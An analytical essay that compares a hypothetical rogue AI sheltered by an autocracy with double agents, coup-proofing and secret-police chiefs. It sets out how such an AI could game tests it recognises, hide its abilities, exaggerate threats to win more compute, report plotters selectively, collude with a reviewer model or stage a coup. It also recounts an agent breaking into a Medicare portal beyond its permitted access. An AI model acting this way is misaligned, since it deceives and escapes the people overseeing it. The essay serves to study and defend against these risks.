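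*Castro's Secrets* (Coffey, 2012), a review of a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, reports that the Cubans had turned or planted more than four dozen CIA agents. Latell, quoted in MercoPress (2012), says Castro ran them all personally and preferred impressionable teenagers without a university education. One defector told Latell that 95% of Cuba's agents worked without pay, so the CIA's money can't have tempted them much. If Cuban officers learned that the CIA was interested in somebody, they tried to recruit him first.

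Low expectations also protected the Cubans. Latell writes that until the summer of 1987 Americans thought of them as "bush-league amateurs", a phrase that appears in SPYSCAPE's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers*. Aspillaga said the Cubans had encouraged this impression. A sheltered AI that hid its skills could benefit in the same way.

Castro responded to Aspillaga's defection by revealing the deception himself. From 6 July, Cuban television showed film of American diplomats picking up packages in the woods outside Havana. Ten people who said they were double agents then held a press conference. The Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reports three different reasons they gave for going public. Time magazine gave a simpler one, that Aspillaga had already blown their cover.

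In September, the Miami Herald quoted a former American counterintelligence official who warned that Aspillaga might himself be misleading the CIA. That is a sensible worry about any defector, but Castro's broadcasts supported the main part of his story, even though they harmed Cuba somewhat.

Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, argues that all of the agency's recruits in East Germany were double agents working for the Stasi, the country's security ministry, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*. Markus Wolf, East Germany's former spymaster, claimed the same in his memoirs. Wolf had an obvious reason to boast, and Fischer had once sued the CIA over its treatment of him. But Robert Gates, a former CIA director, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, also said that double agents had fooled the agency.

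Better agents might have helped the CIA foresee the end of East Germany. Fischer writes that the agency first learned from cable television in 1989 that the Berlin Wall was opening.

### What exposed the deceptions

Some of these victims had good reasons for doubt, but doubts alone rarely ended a deception.

| Deception | What exposed it | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust, 1921–27 | Opperput's flight to Finland | The deceiving service |
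| Double-Cross, until 1945 | Nothing before Germany's defeat | None in time to help |
| Dutch radios, 1942–44 | Two escaped prisoners | Outside the radio link |
| Cuba, early 1960s to 1987 | Aspillaga's defection | The deceiving service |
| East Germany, until 1989 | Accounts by former officials | The deceiving service, after the state collapsed |
| Zhomov, 1987–90 | His failure to leave | The CIA's own test, after a defector had raised doubts |

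Zhomov is the only agent in the table whose victims unmasked him mainly through their own dealings with him. In the other cases, the decisive evidence either came from someone who had seen the operation from the other side or never came. Begoum had advised in 1962 that a service could accept an otherwise unsuitable double agent if it had, or could get, an independent view of both the man and the case.

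This list leaves out most of the deceptions that failed early, because few books are written about spies caught in their first month. The CIA had recognised several KGB plants before 1985 and kept working with them to learn what the KGB wanted. Ames sold the names of these plants first. Careless KGB work also exposed two of the false volunteers that Zhomov had predicted. The list also leaves out deceptions that nobody has discovered. These cases therefore can't show how often a host would be fooled, but they do show which mistakes allow a deception to last.

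Too much suspicion also does harm. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, came to believe that nearly all Soviet volunteers were plants, and his staff paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc. A CIA study in 1971 concluded that most of the sources he had rejected were probably genuine. In 1989, Zhomov's reports helped persuade the CIA to disregard another genuine Russian volunteer. An overly suspicious host could likewise ignore accurate warnings from its AI.

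### What a host can inspect

The host state can test and monitor an AI in ways the CIA could not with Zhomov. He could remember every question the CIA had asked him, but operators can restore a saved version of the AI that has no memory of earlier questions and ask it the same one a thousand times. They can give two copies different information and compare the answers, or put a copy in an invented crisis and see what it does. They can also record everything the AI reads and writes, and examine the model's internal workings, although researchers still understand only part of what they find there.

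Repetition is useful for finding rare misbehaviour. If a copy misbehaves with probability $r$ in each trial, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

With $r$ at one in a thousand, 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of catching it.

However, recent models sometimes recognise tests, and they may behave better in those they recognise. If the AI recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, the same 3,000 trials would catch it only 26% of the time. The operators would need ten times as many trials to get back to 95%. More trials wouldn't help at all if the AI would misbehave only in a situation the operators had never thought to imitate.

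The CIA's offer of escape suggests a better kind of test, in which a disloyal agent can't pass without giving up something he needs. The operators could have the AI prepare a replacement model to take over the payment system, then check whether the replacement works. A disloyal AI would have to give up some of its leverage or do the job badly. A failed test would harm the host much less than the loss of an escape route harmed the CIA. But an honest AI can also fail at a hard job, so the operators would still have to judge why it failed.

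The host also has to wonder how the AI came to it. Intelligence officers call an unannounced volunteer a "walk-in". Begoum says that walk-ins have produced some of the CIA's best operations, but that any of them may be a provocation. The model that reached the autocracy was also a walk-in. Its home government says publicly that it wants the model destroyed, but could have trained it to spoil weapons designs and then let it escape. That would be a strange gamble with a capable AI, but the head of state can't rule it out just because the AI does good work, any more than the CIA could with Zhomov.

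The comparison with spies is least comforting when it comes to defectors. Opperput and Aspillaga could expose deceptions because they belonged to the services that ran them. An AI that deceives its host for its own purposes has no human colleagues who could defect. If operators or foreign officials were involved, one of them might talk. Otherwise, the host lacks the source of information that ended some of the longest deceptions and has to rely on records of the AI's activity.

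### The Medicare portal

An incident in 2026 showed how long such records can go unread. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government released in November.

The agent was an experimental model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics to answer a question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then ran commands at the Medicare portal and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model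 reached anyone's medical records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

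OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until the next day. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later public statement contradicted this claim. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts" (quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

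The Australian government's systems hadn't detected the break-in either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

This case differs from the spy cases because nothing published suggests that the agent was trying to deceive OpenAI. The company had the evidence in its own records, but these covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and it began searching them only after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into. Even a company with extensive records and skilled staff needed outside information to know that it should look.

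But OpenAI could find out afterwards what had happened, whereas the CIA could never replay Zhomov's conversations with the KGB. The autocracy would have the same advantage if it stored its records where the AI couldn't alter them. With only two data centres, it would have far less to search than OpenAI, but also far fewer people to search it.

### Information the AI doesn't supply

A host can easily mistake reports that all depend on the AI for independent ones. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of missing a particular deception. If ten checks are independent, the chance that they all miss it is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If all ten use data that the AI has prepared, they may fail together, and the chance stays close to 50%. A government that relies on such checks could end up in Carl Shulman's Potemkin village, where it receives good reports but doesn't control the AI.

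The autocracy could get independent information from ordinary sources. Engineers at the dam could read the electricity meters by hand and compare the figures with the work the AI says it has done. Bank branches could mail paper totals to the finance ministry every week. Another developer's model could check the original tax records in a building with no connection to the AI. Each check would make it harder for the AI to give every ministry the same false account, though none would reveal its intentions.

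They also wouldn't reveal a copy running abroad. Foreign investigators, cloud companies and victims of break-ins would be the most likely to find one. The host therefore has a reason to stay in contact with outsiders, even though it has to hide the AI from many of them.

An outside source can also lie or be mistaken. The British imprisoned the two men who had told them the truth about the Dutch radios, partly because the Germans had given their own account first. If the developer's home government warned the autocracy that its AI had a second customer, the head of state would know that this government wanted the AI destroyed. He might reasonably ask the AI, as his best investigator, to look into the claim.

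## Rulers who depend on a guardian, and what changes when it is an AI

A head of state who asks his AI to investigate itself relies on the same system for protection and for warnings about that system. Rulers have long had this problem with their armies, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

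### How rulers guard against their guards

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, while McMahon and Slantchev count at least eight from 1950. Hafez al-Asad took power in the last one and ruled until his death in 2000. Quinlivan attributes the survival of his regime and those in Iraq and Saudi Arabia to measures all three shared. The rulers gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives and members of their own religious or ethnic group. They built a second army to balance the regular one, and Saudi Arabia stationed its second army between the regular army and the capital. Several security services, each reporting directly to the ruler, watched the officers and one another. Many rulers also rotate commanders so that none stays long enough to build a personal following.

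Relatives aren't always loyal. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded four brigades, the largest force in Damascus, and Asad began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Asad brought other trusted units into the capital. Rival forces kept Rifaat from seizing power quickly, and the two sides confronted each other for about a month. The brothers then met face to face, and Rifaat backed down and ended up in exile in Geneva.

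Trusted groups are also small. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up 12% of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied about 14 people per 1,000 Syrians, while a state in an internal conflict may need as many as 20. Iraq's Republican Guard began as a small force to protect the regime from coups. During the war with Iran it grew to 28 brigades and had to recruit well beyond Saddam Hussein's circle. After the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the Republican Guard.

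Researchers disagree about how well coup-proofing works. Jonathan Powell (2017) cites several studies that found it can lower the risk of a coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that it gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk high, however long they stay in power. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) describe rival forces as a way to make it harder for plotters to coordinate.

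In *Dictators and their Secret Police*, Greitens argues that a ruler has to choose between coup-proofing and protecting himself from an uprising. Several rival services drawn from groups he trusts protect him best from a coup, but a single service that recruits widely is best against an uprising because it learns more about the population. Divided services know less about whom to arrest, and she argues that they tend to be more violent as a result.

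### Ministers who can judge a plot

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why a ruler may prefer a mediocre minister. A competent minister, or vizier, is better at telling which of the ruler's enemies are likely to win, so he is better at judging when to betray the ruler.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose strong plots succeed 90% of the time, weak plots succeed 10% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. A vizier who joins a plot gets 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If he reports it instead, the plot collapses and he keeps a position worth 60. A vizier who can't tell the plots apart expects 50 from joining, so he reports them all. If he judges correctly with probability $a$, joining a plot that looks strong is worth

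$$100(0.1 + 0.8a)$$

This exceeds 60 once $a$ passes 62.5%. A vizier who is always right expects 90 from joining a strong plot, so the ruler would have to make loyalty worth more than 90.

An AI that reads the officers' messages could probably judge their plots better than any vizier. That skill would let it warn the head of state about a dangerous general, but also recognize when the general was likely to win.

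One of the model's two creators calls it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), which means it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues have been working on a theory that builds on the model, in which the ruler's right-hand man can also try to replace the ruler.

McMahon and Slantchev dispute the conclusion. They argue that a general's competence does not itself harm the ruler, while incompetent commanders waste expensive resources and lose battles. The ruler should therefore appoint the best general he can find and keep him loyal by limiting the general's forces. As evidence, they followed 27 senior Iraqi commanders from the last two years of the war with Iran. If Saddam had wanted competent generals only while the war lasted, one would expect him to have removed them afterwards.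 But two years later, 19 of them had kept their posts or been promoted. Two had died, two had retired, and four could not be found in the records. McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive, and it concerns a single ruler.

For the autocracy, their advice would mean running the most capable model available on a limited number of chips. This should limit the model's ability to do work that needs a lot of compute, such as large-scale searches for software flaws. Limiting resources restrains an army better, because a coup needs tanks and soldiers, while an AI needs very little compute to write a misleading briefing.

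### Inheriting the ruler's enemies

A general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. Mali's army overthrew the president in March 2012, and the country still had to fight the Tuareg rebels. McMahon and Slantchev build their main argument on this point, which they think earlier accounts of the dilemma overlooked.

Their reasoning fits into a short formula. Set the value of ruling the country at 1, and let $b$ be what the general gets from staying loyal. A coup succeeds with probability $p$ and costs him $c$ to attempt. In either case he benefits only if he also survives the outside enemy, which happens with probability $s$. Loyalty is then worth $bs$ and a coup is worth $ps - c$, so if $p$ is larger than $b$, he rebels only when

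$$s > \frac{c}{p - b}$$

A dangerous enemy lowers $s$ and can therefore keep even a powerful general loyal. In the full model, $p$ and $s$ also depend on the general's skill and resources. A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always find a level of resources at which the general won't rebel, although the army may then be too weak to fight well.

The effect is larger if a coup also leaves the army divided. The following example uses invented numbers and isn't from the paper. Loyalty is worth 40 if the regime survives. A coup succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 100 if the new regime then survives. For simplicity, there is no penalty for attempting one.

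| | Weak threat | Strong threat | Guardian the enemy can't harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the enemy if loyal | 95% | 70% | 100% |
| Chance of surviving the enemy after a coup | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Value of loyalty | 38 | 28 | 40 |
| Value of a coup | 63 | 21 | 70 |

A strong enemy threat keeps an ordinary general loyal, but a guardian that the enemy can't harm betrays the ruler however strong the threat is. Here, a "coup" by an AI can mean any attempt to take control, including helping an officer who wants to rule.

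Without a copy abroad, the sheltered AI is in much the same position as the general. A foreign attack that destroyed the two data centres would destroy it too, and its developer's home government would welcome that. The AI therefore has good reason to help defend the host and avoid weakening it.

This changes if the AI has even a small chance of surviving the regime's defeat. Let $u$ be the chance that the AI keeps what it has gained if the enemy wins. Under the strong threat, loyalty is now worth $28 + 12u$ and a coup is worth $21 + 49u$, so the AI does better by staging a coup once $u$ exceeds about 19%. A single copy on rented servers might give it that chance. The host could then keep the AI loyal only by offering it more or by making a coup less likely to succeed. If the enemy can't harm the AI at all, loyalty would have to be worth more than 70, or the coup's chance of success would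 have to fall below 40%.

### Guards who stand aside

A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. These armies therefore have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising, even if they would never attempt a coup. Only a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime makes a competent army loyal.

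Syria's regime prevented coups for decades and still fell this way. In late 2024, rebels advanced from the north and took Damascus in less than two weeks because most of the army stopped fighting. The badly paid conscripts weren't the competent army Paine has in mind, but the result for the ruler was the same.

The sheltered AI would probably survive a revolution better than any general, since almost any new government would want to keep it. Suppose the head of state gives it benefits worth 40, and a rebel leader promises 45 with a 90% chance of keeping his word. Standing aside then has an expected value of 40.5, slightly more than loyalty. Quinlivan points out that an army endangers a ruler by acting against him, but a security service can bring him down by not doing its job. An AI could do the same by ignoring one plot, and this would look like an ordinary intelligence failure.

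### Exaggerated threats

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the outside threat than the ruler does. If the ruler thinks the threat is small, he gives the army few resources, and it stays loyal but can't cope if he is wrong. If he thinks the threat is large, he gives the army more, and the general uses those resources against him if the threat is really small.

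The table shows how the ruler makes this mistake. If he believes the threat is strong, he expects his guardian to compare 28 with 21 and remain loyal. But a guardian that knows the threat is weak compares 38 with 63 and rebels.

McMahon and Slantchev take the ruler's beliefs as given, but a sheltered AI would help form them, because it writes his briefings. An AI that wanted more power could exaggerate the danger from abroad. Because it guards the networks, it could report every harmless scan of a government computer as an attempted attack, and few people in the country could check. The ruler would then give it more chips and wider authority, and would also feel surer of its loyalty.

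False alarms could also have lasting effects on the state. Greitens told Columbia University's Weatherhead East Asian Institute that a ruler's initial view of the threats against him, which can be idiosyncratic, determines how he builds his security services. An AI that arrived before a ruler reorganised those services could influence their design for decades. If it persuaded him that mass protest was a bigger danger than a coup, he might merge his rival services into one and let the AI run it.

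McMahon and Slantchev suggest that a ruler and his army are more likely to disagree after a long peace, because war gives both better evidence about the enemy. In the autocracy, the risk might be highest if the developer's home government had quietly stopped hunting the model and only the AI had noticed. The head of state could guard against this by having a few analysts estimate foreign threats without the AI's help. They could count attempted break-ins with a separate device on the network's outer edge and compare their counts with the AI's.

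### An AI that watches the officers

The autocrat has strong reasons to use the AI for internal security anyway. East Germany's Stasi had one officer for every 166 people, by Greitens's figures, while the Gestapo had about one for every 2,000 around 1940. A country of 20 million would need about 120,000 officers to match the Stasi, but a capable AI could read the country's messages with a few dozen operators. The AI also needs no salary and has no clan members to promote.

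The best-known evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares government contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after protests. Where they had bought more, weather that normally encourages protest had less effect. The police can't control the weather, so this is better evidence than a comparison of places with and without cameras. Companies that won these contracts also later developed more software for both the government and private customers.

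Digital surveillance also seems to change how officials govern. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) found that Chinese counties with new surveillance systems arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. A sanctioned autocracy could therefore buy this technology from China instead of asking a rogue AI to do the surveillance.

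In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang gives a reason for doubt. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a repressive state trains its AI on misleading data. Officers who knew that an AI was reading their messages would likewise stop writing down anything dangerous. They could still leave their phones at home and talk on a walk, and the AI would detect only that they had left the phones behind.

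These studies measured how governments control the public, and none tested whether AI prevents coups. Facial recognition software also has no stake in who rules. Narrow tools like this might ease the choice that Greitens describes, since a ruler who needs fewer people to watch the crowds could keep his security services divided. If the sheltered AI did all the watching, the ruler would instead have a single, completely unified security service.

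Suppose 5 of the country's 500 senior officers are plotting, and the AI flags 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 29 officers, about 25 of them innocent. The AI could get rid of particular officers without lying, by choosing which of the 29 names to report, and the evidence against each would be real. Secret-police chiefs have also used their files selectively, but they could read only a small part of what their services collected.

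Screening appointments works more slowly. If a tenth of senior posts fall vacant each year and the AI vets every candidate, then after seven years more than half of the officers will owe their posts partly to its approval. The AI doesn't need them to know this or feel grateful, because it could favour officers who were unlikely to cut the power to a data centre, such as those who never question an order that arrives by computer. The head of state could prevent this by choosing the commanders at both sites himself and keeping the AI away from their files.

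A head of state who shelters an AI can't rely on the bonds that keep some human guards loyal. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes born in rebellion last unusually long because the leader and his commanders learned to share power during years of fighting. That history makes their deals credible, and the commanders risked their lives beside him. A sheltered AI might also have helped the head of state through a dangerous decade, but if it had a hidden copy abroad, it would have risked much less than he thought.

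### Whether a second AI would report the first

Each of the usual precautions against officers has some equivalent for an AI.

| Precaution | Why it restrains officers | Nearest equivalent for an AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives in key posts | They would probably fall with the ruler | A promise of compute that ends if the ruler falls | His successor could offer the same |
| Rotation | Commanders can't build a following | Restarting the AI without its memories | Each restarted copy has the same tendencies |
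| Rival forces | Each can block the other | Models from different developers in separate buildings | The models might cooperate |
| Overlapping spies | Each can report the other | One model reviews another's work | The reviewer may miss or hide what it finds |

Rival AIs look like the most promising of these. The guardian that the enemy can't harm gets 40 from loyalty and 70 from a coup. Suppose the host adds a second AI with different goals, which would report any plot it noticed and so reduce the first AI's chance of success from 70% to 30%. A coup attempted alone would then be worth 30. If the two AIs plotted together and split the winnings equally, a 70% chance of success would give each of them 35, so both would still do better to stay loyal.

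The calculation changes if the AIs are much stronger together, because each expects more than 40 from a coup once their joint chance of success passes 80%. It also changes if they have the same goals, because then neither minds which of them wins and the prize isn't really divided. That is another reason to choose a second model from a different developer, though models trained on much of the same text may still resemble each other.

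Economists have found that competing programs can cooperate without any agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs setting prices in a simulated market learned to keep them above the competitive level without communicating, and punished a rival that undercut them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models also settled on high prices, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high those prices were.

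Keeping prices high is very different from carrying out a coup. The programs also played the same simple game many times and could see each other's prices, whereas two sealed AIs in the autocracy might never observe each other's choices. The experiments are more relevant to shirking. If two models review each other's code, each could learn that strict reviews bring strict reviews in return, and both might become lenient without planning anything against the host.

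Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) tested a more careful arrangement in *AI Control*. They treated GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, as a programmer that might deliberately hide flaws in its code. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they assumed to be trustworthy, picked out suspicious code for a limited number of human checks. This caught many more of the hidden flaws than random checks would have. The host would face Egorov and Sonin's choice again, because the model it trusts more is less able to recognise a clever betrayal.

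They also tried using a second copy of GPT-4 as the reviewer. To find out whether it was covering for the first copy, they could plant flaws in some code and see whether it reported the flaws. The autocracy's operators could do the same with a forged plan for a coup. The test works only if the reviewer can't tell the forgery from a real plot.

A second AI might also falsely accuse the first. If it persuaded the head of state to switch off its rival, it would become the only supplier and could demand better terms. Quinlivan describes rival security services as sellers competing for one demanding buyer, and such sellers have reason to discredit each other. The head of state would need engineers who could examine the evidence without help from either AI. If he had none, he would have to choose which AI to believe, and that AI would then investigate the other.

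## Secret-police and intelligence chiefs who gained leverage over their rulers

Rulers have often relied on one man to tell them who was plotting against them. Secret-police and intelligence chiefs are a useful comparison for the sheltered AI because much of their power came from what they knew. Some kept their posts for decades, and others were removed and jailed in a single afternoon.

A chief can gain power over a ruler in three ways: he can become too dangerous to dismiss, steer the ruler's policy, or take the ruler's place. These don't always go together. A chief who is too dangerous to dismiss may care little about policy outside his own agency. A trusted adviser may steer policy for years and still lose his position over a single letter.

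### Sejanus and Fouché

Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, for most of Tiberius's reign. In AD 26, Tiberius left Rome and soon settled on Capri. According to the historian Tacitus, Sejanus encouraged him to leave, partly because guardsmen carried the emperor's letters. Sejanus could then influence who saw Tiberius and what he read. Over the next few years, Tiberius exiled or imprisoned several of his relatives who stood in Sejanus's way.

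In 31, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a warning about Sejanus by a trusted slave, according to the historian Josephus. Sejanus had needed to stop every such warning, and this one got through. Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent him to Rome with a long letter for the Senate. Sejanus went to hear it expecting a promotion, but the letter gradually turned into a denunciation. Macro had already sent the guardsmen back to their camp with a promise of money, and Sejanus died the same day.

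Joseph Fouché, France's police minister, relied on files and on contacts in every political camp. In November 1799, he did nothing to stop the coup that brought Napoleon to power. Napoleon abolished Fouché's ministry in 1802, restored it with him in charge in 1804, and dismissed him in 1810 after discovering that he had sounded out Britain about peace without permission. When Napoleon demanded his papers, Fouché claimed to have burned them.

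Napoleon reappointed Fouché in 1815. After the defeat at Waterloo, Fouché led the provisional government and helped Louis XVIII return to the throne. Although Fouché had voted to execute the king's brother, Louis made him police minister again, then dismissed him within months. Fouché could make himself useful to almost any ruler, but rulers could still dismiss him.

### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, under eight presidents. He was seven years past the compulsory retirement age when he died in office in May 1972, according to Time.

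The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of a 1976 Senate report on the intelligence agencies, helps explain the FBI's leverage over presidents. The FBI gave presidents of both parties information about their opponents, often without being asked, and this strengthened its position whoever was in power. In 1964, for instance, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover sent a squad (31 people, according to *Time*) to the Democratic convention, where it reported to President Johnson's aides on quarrels within the party.

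Members of Congress also knew that the FBI held damaging information about politicians. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, said in 1971 that fear of surveillance could limit a politician's freedom as effectively as surveillance itself. Hoover could therefore have leverage over politicians he had no file on, if they thought he might have one.

Presidents supplied some of the most dangerous material themselves by asking the FBI for favours. When an aide told the FBI executive Cartha DeLoach that Johnson wanted no record of one request, DeLoach made one anyway. He told the Church Committee that he thought any instruction from the White House should be on record. Under President Nixon, the FBI tapped the telephones of journalists and officials, and the White House later arranged to take the records from the FBI. Time reported Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman's explanation that Hoover "was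 not above blackmailing the President" with them. Ehrlichman was answering a lawsuit over the wiretaps and had an obvious interest in blaming Hoover, who had died.

The evidence that Hoover was useful, popular and feared is stronger than the evidence that he blackmailed a president. He could also give way to one. In 1968, DeLoach refused a late-night White House request for telephone records from the campaign of Nixon's running mate, Spiro Agnew. Johnson then got on the phone and insisted. Hoover told DeLoach to keep refusing, but ordered the records check the next day.

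Hoover's immediate superiors, the attorneys general, had less success controlling him. Nicholas Katzenbach, a former attorney general, told the Church Committee that Hoover had it "both ways", because the attorney general took responsibility for the FBI's work while Hoover's reputation protected him from the attorney general. The problem continued after Hoover's death: in 1974, the Justice Department investigated COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign to disrupt political groups, and agreed to work from summaries that the FBI had written.

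### Montesinos's videotapes

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990 with no political experience and no real party. He put Vladimiro Montesinos, a lawyer and former army officer, in charge of the intelligence service. Montesinos bribed politicians, judges and journalists on a huge scale, made them sign receipts, and secretly filmed many of them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts and tapes to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

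| Recipient | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000–$20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000–$10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

Television owners were already rich, but McMillan and Zoido think they also had a much stronger bargaining position than opposition politicians. Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority in 2000, and Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members to fill the gap. He bribed 17, more than he needed, so that none of them could demand more money by threatening to withdraw support. But any popular channel could expose him on its own, so he had to bribe the owners of all of them.

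Vladimiro Montesinos's tapes kept the people he had bribed from turning on him. They also gave him the power to destroy President Fujimori, and McMillan and Zoido conclude that Fujimori therefore couldn't fire him.

Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief to Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, bribed the country's television stations except for Channel N, a small cable station. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, and its owners, who published a respected newspaper, may have been impossible to buy. On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman showed reporters a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Channel N played it repeatedly. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire". The larger channels soon broadcast the tape too, and within months both men had fled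 the country.

Montesinos is the clearest case of a chief whom a ruler couldn't safely dismiss. But he appeared in his own recordings, so they protected him only while they stayed secret, and somebody could steal them.

### Beria and Kim Jae-gyu

When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria took charge of a ministry that combined the Soviet Union's ordinary and secret police. He no longer had a ruler above him, and his colleagues were afraid of him. He quickly released about a million prisoners and argued for a softer policy in East Germany.

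Beria's colleagues moved against him on 26 June. His men guarded the Kremlin, so Nikita Khrushchev and the other plotters brought in army officers with hidden weapons. The officers arrested Beria during a meeting and waited until dark to drive him away. A court had him shot that December. Beria knew damaging things about all his colleagues, but such information gives the most leverage over people who each fear being exposed alone. His colleagues shared responsibility for many of the same crimes, and because they acted together, he could not single one of them out to threaten.

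Kim Jae-gyu, head of South Korea's Central Intelligence Agency, is the only chief in this group known to have killed his ruler. On 26 October 1979, he shot President Park Chung-hee and Park's security chief, Cha Ji-chul, at a private dinner. Cha was a rival who had better access to the president. Kim then went to army headquarters with the army's chief of staff, apparently hoping for support. When the generals learned who had shot Park, they arrested Kim, and the government hanged him the following May.

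Chun Doo-hwan gained the most. He ran the army's security service and took charge of the investigation into Park's death. That December, he used the investigation to arrest the chief of staff and seize control of the army. By the next September he was president. An AI that serves as its host's best investigator would have a similar opportunity after a ruler's sudden death, though it would need officers willing to make the arrests.

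### How Stalin removed his chiefs

Stalin appears to have had much less trouble with his secret-police chiefs. Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov each ran the NKVD for a little over two years before Stalin replaced them, and he later had both men shot. Viktor Abakumov became minister of state security in 1946. Stalin had him arrested five years later, and Stalin's successors executed him in 1954.

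Stalin made sure that someone inside the secret police would gain from its chief's fall. Thomson's *Watching the Watchers* describes how Yezhov purged Yagoda's officers after replacing him, and how Beria, as Yezhov's deputy, then worked to undermine Yezhov. Abakumov fell after one of his own investigators denounced him in a letter to the leadership. Stalin also gave Yagoda and Yezhov other ministries before arresting them, which separated them from their files and their men.

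A little arithmetic shows why this mattered. Let $K$ be the harm a chief does to the ruler by staying, $H$ the harm if his secrets come out, and $r$ the chance that they come out when the ruler dismisses him. Dismissal makes sense if

$$K > rH$$

With $H$ at 100 and $r$ at 0.5, the ruler should keep a chief who does him less than 50 units of damage. If $r$ is only 0.02, he should dismiss a chief who does him more than 2. Stalin kept $r$ low because a transferred chief lost his files, an arrested one couldn't speak in public, and no newspaper would have printed what he knew. Fujimori had no such protection, because Montesinos kept the tapes and paid the television channels.

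Stalin's method had drawbacks that few rulers could accept. It required a large supply of ambitious deputies and enough terror to make standing by a fallen chief suicidal. It also replaced one chief with a more capable one, Beria. Xi Jinping achieved something similar in China with less bloodshed. Thomson notes that Xi ousted the security chief Zhou Yongkang, who was then arrested for corruption, and created a new commission under his own leadership.

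### The chiefs nobody writes about

People remember Hoover and Montesinos because they were unusual. Suppose that 10 of 100 security chiefs gain real leverage over their rulers. If historians write about 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 famous chiefs, or 47%, will have had such leverage. A reader who generalised from the famous cases would overestimate its frequency almost fivefold.

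Belarus is a contrasting case. The political scientists Baturo and Olar count eight heads of its security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Seven moved to other senior jobs, including two who became ambassadors and two who ran state companies, and the eighth retired. Baturo and Olar consider this typical of how long-lasting autocrats manage their senior officials.

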